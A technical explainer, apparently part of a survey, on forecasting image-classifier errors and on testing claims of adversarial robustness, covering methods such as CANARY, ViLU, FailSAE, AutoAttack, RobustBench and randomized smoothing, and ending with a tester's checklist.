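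Adversarial attacks can make a model's confidence useless for predicting its errors. In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2024) tested a rule that predicts ResNet-50 will be right when its confidence is above 0.7 and wrong otherwise. They averaged the rule's accuracy on the model's right answers with its accuracy on the wrong ones, so guessing would score 50%. The rule scored 77.5% on unaltered ImageNet photographs but only 50.3% on photographs altered with the PGD attack.

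### Checking whether an image is typical of its class

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, uses some of the information that confidence leaves out. It works as follows:

1. Take the list of numbers that the network computes just before the class scores.
2. Remove the part that lies along the 512 main directions in which correctly classified training photographs vary. These directions mostly separate the classes, which the confidence already reflects.
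3. Compare what is left with correctly classified training photographs of the predicted class, and measure the distance to the 100th nearest.
4. Convert the confidence and the distance into percentiles, using correctly classified validation photographs.
5. Combine the two into one score.

The score is

w·ln(s₁) + (1 − w)·ln(s₂)

where s₁ is the share of those validation photographs with no more confidence than the new image, s₂ is the share with a greater distance, and w is a weight. A low score means a high risk. Suppose that w is 0.8 and two images both have s₁ = 0.6. If one is fairly typical of its predicted class, with s₂ = 0.5, it scores −0.55. If the other is farther away than 98% of the validation photographs, so that s₂ = 0.02, it scores −1.19.

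Shin and Kim chose w separately for each network, using only ordinary ImageNet photographs. They tested each of five networks on 77 sets of images: 75 sets with computer-generated distortions, ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, graffiti and other artistic versions of objects. By their main measure of ranking quality, CANARY did at least as well as confidence in 382 of the 385 tests. By AUROC, it did so in 379, and trailed by at most 0.0002 in the other six.

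The gains were also small, however:

| Network | ImageNet-A, confidence | ImageNet-A, CANARY | ImageNet-R, confidence | ImageNet-R, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.554 | 0.556 | 0.824 | 0.831 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.684 | 0.687 | 0.827 | 0.829 |
| Swin-B (another transformer) | 0.669 | 0.680 | 0.820 | 0.839 |

Across all 77 sets, CANARY raised ViT-B/16's average AUROC from 0.8537 to 0.8545, which means it would correctly rank about eight more of every 10,000 pairs of an error and a correct answer. It helped most on networks whose confidence predicted errors poorly, so a tester can estimate the benefit from ordinary validation photographs. Adding CANARY to confidence is safe and takes little compute, but most of the confident errors in ImageNet-A remain hard to detect.

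### Learning from a model's past errors

A forecaster can also learn from examples of right and wrong answers. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network in this way to predict CLIP's errors. The network receives the vectors of the image and of the class text that CLIP chose, along with a weighted average of the vectors of all the class texts. The weights depend on the image, so the average can reveal close alternatives. In one example, CLIP labelled an American Eskimo dog "Siberian husky" with high confidence, and ViLU rated the answer as high risk.

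On ImageNet, ViLU reached an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.808 for confidence. When set to catch 95% of CLIP's errors, ViLU also flagged 47.4% of the correct answers, while confidence flagged 71.3%. Most of the gain came from comparing the image with CLIP's answer. The AUROC was 0.787 with the image's vector alone and 0.888 with the vector of the chosen text added.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, tried to predict the type of failure as well. They used a sparse autoencoder to break CLIP's internal activations down into 49,152 features, each of which may correspond to a concept such as "acoustic guitar". For each image, they kept the 300 most active features and passed them to a small network with four possible answers:

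- CLIP is correct.
- CLIP misclassifies an ordinary photograph.
- CLIP misclassifies an out-of-distribution image, meaning one unlike the usual data. Here these were photographs with added noise, blur, spatter or changed colour saturation.
- CLIP misclassifies an adversarial image, made with PGD or a patch.

They trained the small network first, then adjusted the autoencoder along with it to make the autoencoder's features more useful for predicting failures. When they grouped the three types of error together, the AUROC was 0.939 on CIFAR-10, 0.856 on CIFAR-100 and 0.814 on ImageNet. For two other versions of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, the AUROC was between 0.705 and 0.750 on ImageNet.

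Telling the types apart was harder. On CIFAR-10, FailSAE put 88.0% of images in the right category, but its average success rate across the four categories was only 66.3%, so it did worse on the less common ones. The categories also reflect how the researchers made an image rather than why CLIP failed. A blurred photograph that CLIP misclassifies counts as an out-of-distribution failure even if CLIP also misclassified the original.

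### Predicting errors before the model answers

All these forecasts require running the model first, because they use its answer or its internal activations. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) made forecasts from the image and the question alone. The researchers gave 17,056 multiple-choice questions about photographs to GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers counted an error only if all three answers were wrong.

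The forecaster uses a fourth model, the small Qwen3-VL-4B. Its inputs are that model's internal state after processing the image and question, and 22 measures of the model's uncertainty about its answer. It predicted the larger models' errors with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81. One likely reason this works is that questions hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

GPT-5 also sorted the errors into 12 types, such as counting, spatial relations and misread text. When two models got the same question wrong, their errors were of the same type 71% to 76% of the time. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because some types are much more common than others. If half of all errors were of one type, two unrelated errors would match at least 25% of the time. Both models in a pair were wrong on only 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong.

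The forecaster could also partly predict the type of error. Its first guess was right for 50% to 66% of errors, and one of its first two guesses was right for 73% to 78%.

### When errors are rare

An AUROC of 0.8 or 0.9 sounds high, but most of the resulting flags can still be false alarms. Suppose that a model labels 10,000 images and gets 5% of them wrong. A forecaster catches 80% of the errors and raises false alarms on 20% of the correct answers:

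| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Correct answers | 1,900 | 7,600 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,300 | 7,700 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 2,300 flagged images, or 17%, are errors. The flags are still useful, because checking 23% of the images finds 80% of the errors. If the model got 20% of the images wrong, the same forecaster would flag 1,600 errors and 1,600 correct answers, so half of its flags would be right.

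This difference doesn't affect AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common errors are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does. It is roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over all thresholds. On CIFAR-10, confidence had an AUROC of 0.93 but a precision-recall area of only 0.43, compared with 0.05 for random flags. At the thresholds Hou and colleagues chose, between 25% and 43% of the flagged questions were errors.

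### Where to set the threshold

The threshold is the risk score above which the forecaster flags an image. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for the forecaster in the example, assuming the scores of errors and of correct answers each follow a bell curve of the same width. The forecaster's AUROC is then about 0.88, close to ViLU's on ImageNet.

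| Errors caught | Images flagged | Share of flags that are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 475 of 500 | about 5,080 | 9% |
| 400 of 500 | 2,300 | 17% |
| 250 of 500 | about 690 | 36% |
| 100 of 500 | about 155 | 65% |

The best threshold depends on costs. If a check costs $1 and always corrects an error, and a missed error costs $20, checking saves money on average when an answer has more than a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong. A risk score that only ranks images doesn't give that chance, so the tester first has to measure, on labelled images, how often answers with each score are wrong.

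The confidence threshold has to be set for each model. In Han and Zhang's tests on unaltered ImageNet photographs, a threshold of 0.9 scored 78.7% for ResNet-50 but only 58.3% for a vision transformer. A threshold of 0.7 scored 78.3% for the transformer.

### What data to fit the forecaster on

Han and Zhang also trained networks to predict from an image whether another model would classify it correctly. They compared training on ordinary photographs, distorted ones and images altered by attacks. The attacked images gave the best average results, but only when the changes were small. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 74.3% after training on images changed by at most one step out of 255, and 49.7% when the limit was eight steps. The researchers suggest that slightly altered images lie close to the boundary between right and wrong answers and so give more information about where it is.

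Their final version, SuperMentor, averaged 70.4% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with 65.1% for the best confidence threshold. However, four of the nine types of test image in this average came from attacks, which favours a forecaster trained on attacks:

| Test images | Best confidence threshold | SuperMentor |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 78.7% | 73.3% |
| Photographs with noise | 73.0% | 69.2% |
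| Photographs altered with PGD | 51.7% | 73.1% |

A tester who expects only ordinary photographs would do better using confidence scores, at least for this network. If the data are available, training on every type of failure is better than training on one, and on CIFAR-10 it raised the average from 74.3% to 78.4%.

The fitting data should also come from the task the tester will use the model for. ViLU needed only about 2.5% of the ImageNet data to do better than confidence on ImageNet. When Lafon and colleagues trained it on captioned pictures from the web and tested it on 12 other sets, most of its advantage disappeared. To catch 95% of errors, it wrongly flagged an average of 68.6% of correct answers, compared with 70.5% for confidence. It did worse than confidence on four of the sets, most clearly on a set of car models, where it wrongly flagged 84.1% of correct answers, compared with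 73.4% for confidence.

### Whether to use the model's internals

The methods differ in the access they require:

| Method | What it uses for a new image |
|---|---|
| Confidence | The model's probabilities |
| CANARY | The probabilities and the features just before the class scores |
| ViLU | CLIP's image and text vectors |
| FailSAE | Activations from inside CLIP's image network |
| SuperMentor | The image only |
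| Hou and colleagues' forecaster | The image and question, processed by another model |

Internal activations often help predict errors. When Ma and colleagues trained SuperMentor on their own ImageNet test, it reached an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.814 for FailSAE. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations with the model's confidence. The classifiers did better in seven of 12 combinations of model and task. In the other five, a tester would have gained nothing from access to the activations.

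A forecaster that uses a model's internals may also learn to detect something simpler than errors. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) concluded that forecasters of counting errors that read the image network probably scored well because they picked up on the complexity of the scene. Models miscount more often in crowded pictures, so a forecaster can do well by detecting crowding. It would then be little help in predicting which of two equally crowded pictures a model will miscount. A tester can check for this by comparing the forecasts for wrong and correct answers on pictures with the same number of objects.

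A tester without access to a vision-language model's internals can ask the model to show its evidence. In *SIEVES* (2026), the model gives its reasoning along with crops of the relevant parts of the picture. A separate forecaster then judges whether the answer is right, whether the crops come from the right place, and whether they support the answer.

### What a forecaster can miss

A forecaster trained on known failures may miss new kinds. FailSAE was tested on the same distortions and attacks it was trained on, so its scores don't show how it would handle others. Han and Zhang tested SuperMentor on kinds of image it had never seen. Guessing would score 50%. SuperMentor scored about 70% on objects moved to different backgrounds, but only 62.6% on sketches and 62.2% on artistic versions.

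CANARY has a different weakness. If an image really is typical of the wrong class, it will be close to that class's training photographs, so its distance from them will not be unusual.

A forecaster that passes tests on fixed attacks may fail against images optimised to fool both it and the model. Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that reliably detecting altered images is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

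### Why a forecast doesn't describe the risky scenes

A forecaster gives a risk score to an existing image. Even a perfect forecaster wouldn't show what the flagged images have in common, so a tester would still have to put that into words and test the description on new images, as with any failure group.

Shin and Kim found that a network makes more errors on classes whose correctly classified training photographs vary more in the features that CANARY uses. The rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.64, depending on the network. A tester could use this variation to decide which classes to examine first, but it doesn't show whether the network fails on, say, sports cars at night or seen from above.

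FailSAE's features are easier to describe in words. Of the 1,000 features most often active when CLIP was right, 703 were specific to particular classes. Of the 1,000 most often active when it misclassified ordinary photographs, only 586 were class-specific, and more were ambiguous or related to style. This comparison shows what changes inside CLIP when it fails, but not what in the scene causes the change. Many of the features are also hard to name. Ma and colleagues inspected the 2,458 features with the highest average activity and found a consistent, class-related concept in only 25.5% of them.

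The names of the 12 failure types in Hou and colleagues' study describe skills. To test whether such names are useful, they gave the models a checklist of all 12 types before each question. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points for Claude 4.5 Haiku but rose by 2.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.3 for GPT-5 Nano. They also trained Qwen3-VL-4B to write a hint for each picture about what to look at, which raised accuracy by 3.8 to 7.7 points. The gain disappeared when the hint came from a different picture, so the useful information was in the details of each picture. Knowing that a model tends to fail at counting doesn't tell a tester whether it will miscount the objects in a particular picture.

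## Testing a claim that a model resists fooling

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. Developers usually report the network's robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy on attacked images, such as 70% on CIFAR-10 when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. A tester has to find out whether that figure is right and which kinds of image it applies to.

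### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f_θ is the network, x an image with label y, L the loss and E the average over the training data. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly, so each round of training approximates it:

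1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on each to raise the loss.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the network as it now is.

The attacks greatly increase the computation needed for training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times for the whole training. They saved computation by training mostly on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-sized images with a three-step attack.

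Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design:

| Test set and budget | Robust models | Their average accuracy without attack | Average gap to ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points |
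| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points |

The gaps are approximate because, for about half of the models, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact design and used one for a related design. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points. The ordinary networks also had different training recipes, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

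### Why a failed attack proves little

True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no change within the budget causes an error. An attack can find a change that causes an error, but it can't show that none exists. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore only an upper bound, which a better attack may lower.

An attack can fail because of poor settings, such as too few restarts or an unsuitable loss. It can also fail because the gradient is masked, which means it gives the attacker no useful direction even though a small change would fool the model. For example, suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD doesn't move. A change big enough to reach the next level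 can still alter the model's answer.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as resistant to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks adapted to each of these broke six completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training.

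An adapted attack works around the part of the defence that hides the gradient:

- If a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, the attacker runs it normally but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. For rounding, the attacker can simply pretend that the output equals the input.
- If the defence changes the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random changes, as in expectation over transformation.
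- If the defence runs the image through a long loop that makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

Designers who try to adapt an attack to their own defence can still miss the defence's weakness. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more published defences whose designers had tried this. Adversarial training can itself mask gradients, because a network can learn to defeat the short attack used in training without resisting longer ones. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), this happened under some settings with TRADES, a popular version of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary and attacked images.

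### Watching the attack as it runs

A tester might hope to judge a model's robustness from the course of an attack as well as its final result. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD attacks on three small convolutional networks. The networks classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Their accuracy was:

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
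|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacked images, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Attacked images, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

During the attacks, the average loss rose similarly for the two robust networks and ended only 0.05 apart. Durgule concluded that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, because the networks' accuracies differed by 60 points at a budget of 0.2. However, the curves came from attacks with a budget of 0.1, at which the two networks were about equally accurate, so similar curves are unsurprising.

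The gradient directions are better evidence for the conclusion. At the start of the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 for one robust network and 0.20 for the other, although their accuracies at that budget differed by only 2.3 points. A smooth search is therefore weak evidence of how robust a model is. The table also shows that a result at a budget of 0.1 can't replace one at 0.2, so a tester has to attack at the budget in the claim.

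### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers could test defences without tuning an attack for each one. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD with their loss based on gaps between scores
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Square Attack is included partly to catch models whose gradients are masked. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models, and *Auto-ART* reports that earlier evaluations had often overestimated robust accuracy by more than ten points.

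RobustBench ranks models using AutoAttack. It generally excludes defences that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop for each answer, because these often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust. Defences with provable guarantees are an exception. Testers can submit adapted attacks, and the ranking lists the best-known robust accuracy next to AutoAttack's figure.

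On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, an ordinary network has a robust accuracy of 0%, and four published defences score between 0% and 1.35%. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they had measured with PGD.

AutoAttack can also be too weak, as these entries show:

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best-known accuracy | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with a replacement gradient |
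| MeanSparse, on an older network | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with a replacement gradient |
| Neural ODE layer, on an existing network | 71.28% | 64.20% | Images transferred from the existing network |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack |

*MeanSparse* (2024) introduced a step that removes small variations in a trained network's internal features, and reported that it raised the record from 71.07% to 72.08%. Under the adapted attack, the altered network scores about two points lower than the original. The newer network scores 73.71% without MeanSparse, and the apparent gain of 1.6 points from adding it becomes a loss of 0.6 under the adapted attack. Testers should be especially wary of a small gain from a component that interferes with gradients.

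### Current robust accuracy

After these corrections, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 and 93.68% accuracy on ordinary images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from a vision transformer that is not in the ranking. Trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and 50 million generated images, it reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on ordinary images.

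On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with a transformer of about a billion parameters, trained on about a billion images. Bunzel reports that the highest entry in the public ranking scores 62.12%. That entry also uses MeanSparse, so an adapted attack might lower that score. The ImageNet figures are for a budget of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget, so a tester can't compare them directly with the CIFAR-10 figures.

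### How far larger models and more data can help

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether scale alone could solve the problem on CIFAR-10. They trained convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms but do not change E. Another version of the formula also accounts for the quality of the generated images.

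The fit indicated that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data. A network with 79 million parameters and more training images reached 71.59% robust accuracy, while an earlier one with 267 million parameters and the same training budget reached 70.69%. But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

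To find out what the remaining 10% might be, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled this network. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their original class. On 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 7,371/9,273, or 79.49%.

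The agreement between the two estimates of 90% is suggestive but weak. One extrapolates far beyond any network the team trained, and the other comes from three people who knew the project. Those three also misread more than a tenth of the images in unaltered form, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. Still, with perturbations of 8/255 on such small images, some "errors" are reasonable answers, and a perfect score may be the wrong goal.

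Progress since then fits the prediction of slow gains. Wu and colleagues' transformer raised the CIFAR-10 record by 1.3 points. The record is still 15 points below the predicted ceiling, so this gain doesn't test the ceiling.

### Certificates from random noise

A certificate is a proof that no change of a given size can alter the model's answer for a particular image, whatever the attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) described a method that works with large networks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It turns any classifier into a smoothed one:

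1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the highest probability of any other label. The smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

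The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

This number comes from the simple case where a flat boundary separates two classes. If 90% of the noisy copies stay on the same side as the image, the image must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, or 0.64, from the boundary. The theorem shows that, with the same probabilities, no other shape of boundary lets a smaller change to the image alter the smoothed answer.

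The tester has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. Sampling also limits the radius the tester can guarantee. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can conclude at that confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9.

In a 224-by-224 photograph, an L2 distance of 0.64 typically changes each value by less than half a colour step. A certificate that covered every L-infinity change of 8/255 would need an L2 radius of 12.2, far more than 100,000 copies can certify with this amount of noise. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier gave the correct, certified answer for 49% of test photographs at a radius of 0.5.

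The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, one image at a time, and not the network inside it. It guarantees that the label stays the same within the certified radius, even if that label is wrong. If the network labels 90% of the noisy copies of a meaningless pattern "baseball", that label gets the same radius of 0.64.

Other methods can prove robustness in L-infinity, though usually with much lower accuracy. One small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy must lie between the two, whereas an attack alone would give only the upper bound. But the network classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

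### Resistance to one family and not another

A model that resists small changes to photographs may still fail on other images. The Fashion-MNIST network trained at a budget of 0.1 lost nearly all its resistance when the budget doubled to 0.2. Training with PGD gave no protection against Borji's degraded photographs. Retraining on one kind of fooling image can leave a model vulnerable to another.

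The norm determines which changes count as small. Turning one black CIFAR-10 pixel white is an L2 change of 1.73, almost the same as moving every value in the image by 8/255. In L-infinity, the one-pixel change is 32 times as large as the other, so a claim about changes of up to 8/255 doesn't cover it. Some resistance can carry over between norms. Wang and colleagues trained their largest model only against L-infinity changes, yet it beat earlier models trained that way by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 points under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

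Patches and stickers change a small area by a large amount, so they too fall outside the usual budgets. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik found that randomised smoothing and adversarial training with PGD gave very limited protection against physical attacks such as patterned eyeglass frames and stickers on stop signs.

Robust models also disagree with people about pictures generated from scratch rather than made by slightly altering a photograph. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four ImageNet classifiers trained at 4/255. They used an evolutionary search over the inputs to an image generator to look for pictures on which two of the classifiers favoured different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between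 the same two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

Each of the four classifiers matched an individual participant's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because exactly one classifier in each pair could agree with any given answer. So the result shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. It doesn't show that robust models in general guess at random. The comparison is fairer for 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

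Unusual scenes also need their own tests, because training AlexNet on odd poses of some objects helped it only a little with new objects from the same classes. Even without an attack, the ImageNet model with a robust accuracy of 62.12% mislabels 21.2% of ordinary test photographs.

### A checklist for the tester

The order matters, because a cheap test can refute a claim before anyone pays for an expensive one.

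1. **Write down the claim.** It needs a test set, a norm, a budget and the exact version of the model. Measure accuracy without an attack, and compare it with an ordinary network of the same design. The tester can then state what the defence costs.
2. **Run PGD at the claimed budget, with many steps and several restarts.** If accuracy falls below the claimed figure, the claim is false. If it doesn't, the tester can say only that the model withstood this attack with these settings.
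3. **Look for masked gradients.** Many steps should do at least as well as one, a white-box attack should beat Square Attack and transferred images, and a very large budget should defeat the model completely. If any of these checks fails, the gradient attack's result says little about the model.
4. **Run AutoAttack.** The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the tester can compare it with the figures on RobustBench for the same test set and budget.
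5. **Adapt an attack to the defence.** Someone other than the designer should work around every component that blocks, randomises or distorts the gradient. The lowest accuracy from any attack is the best-known robust accuracy, and it is still an upper bound.
6. **Calculate certificates if the method allows it.** The share of images with a correct, certified answer is a lower bound on robust accuracy for that norm and radius, at the stated confidence. Only this step lets the tester rule out attacks that nobody has invented yet.
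7. **Repeat the attacks at other budgets and in other norms.** The tester can then say how quickly resistance fades, but only for the changes tested.
8. **Show the successful images to people.** If people also give the new label, or can't tell what the picture shows, the tester should report those images separately from the model's clear mistakes.
9. **Test fooling images, patches and new photographs of unusual scenes.** Each needs its own error rate. A model that has passed every earlier test has shown only that it resists limited changes to the kind of photograph in the test set.
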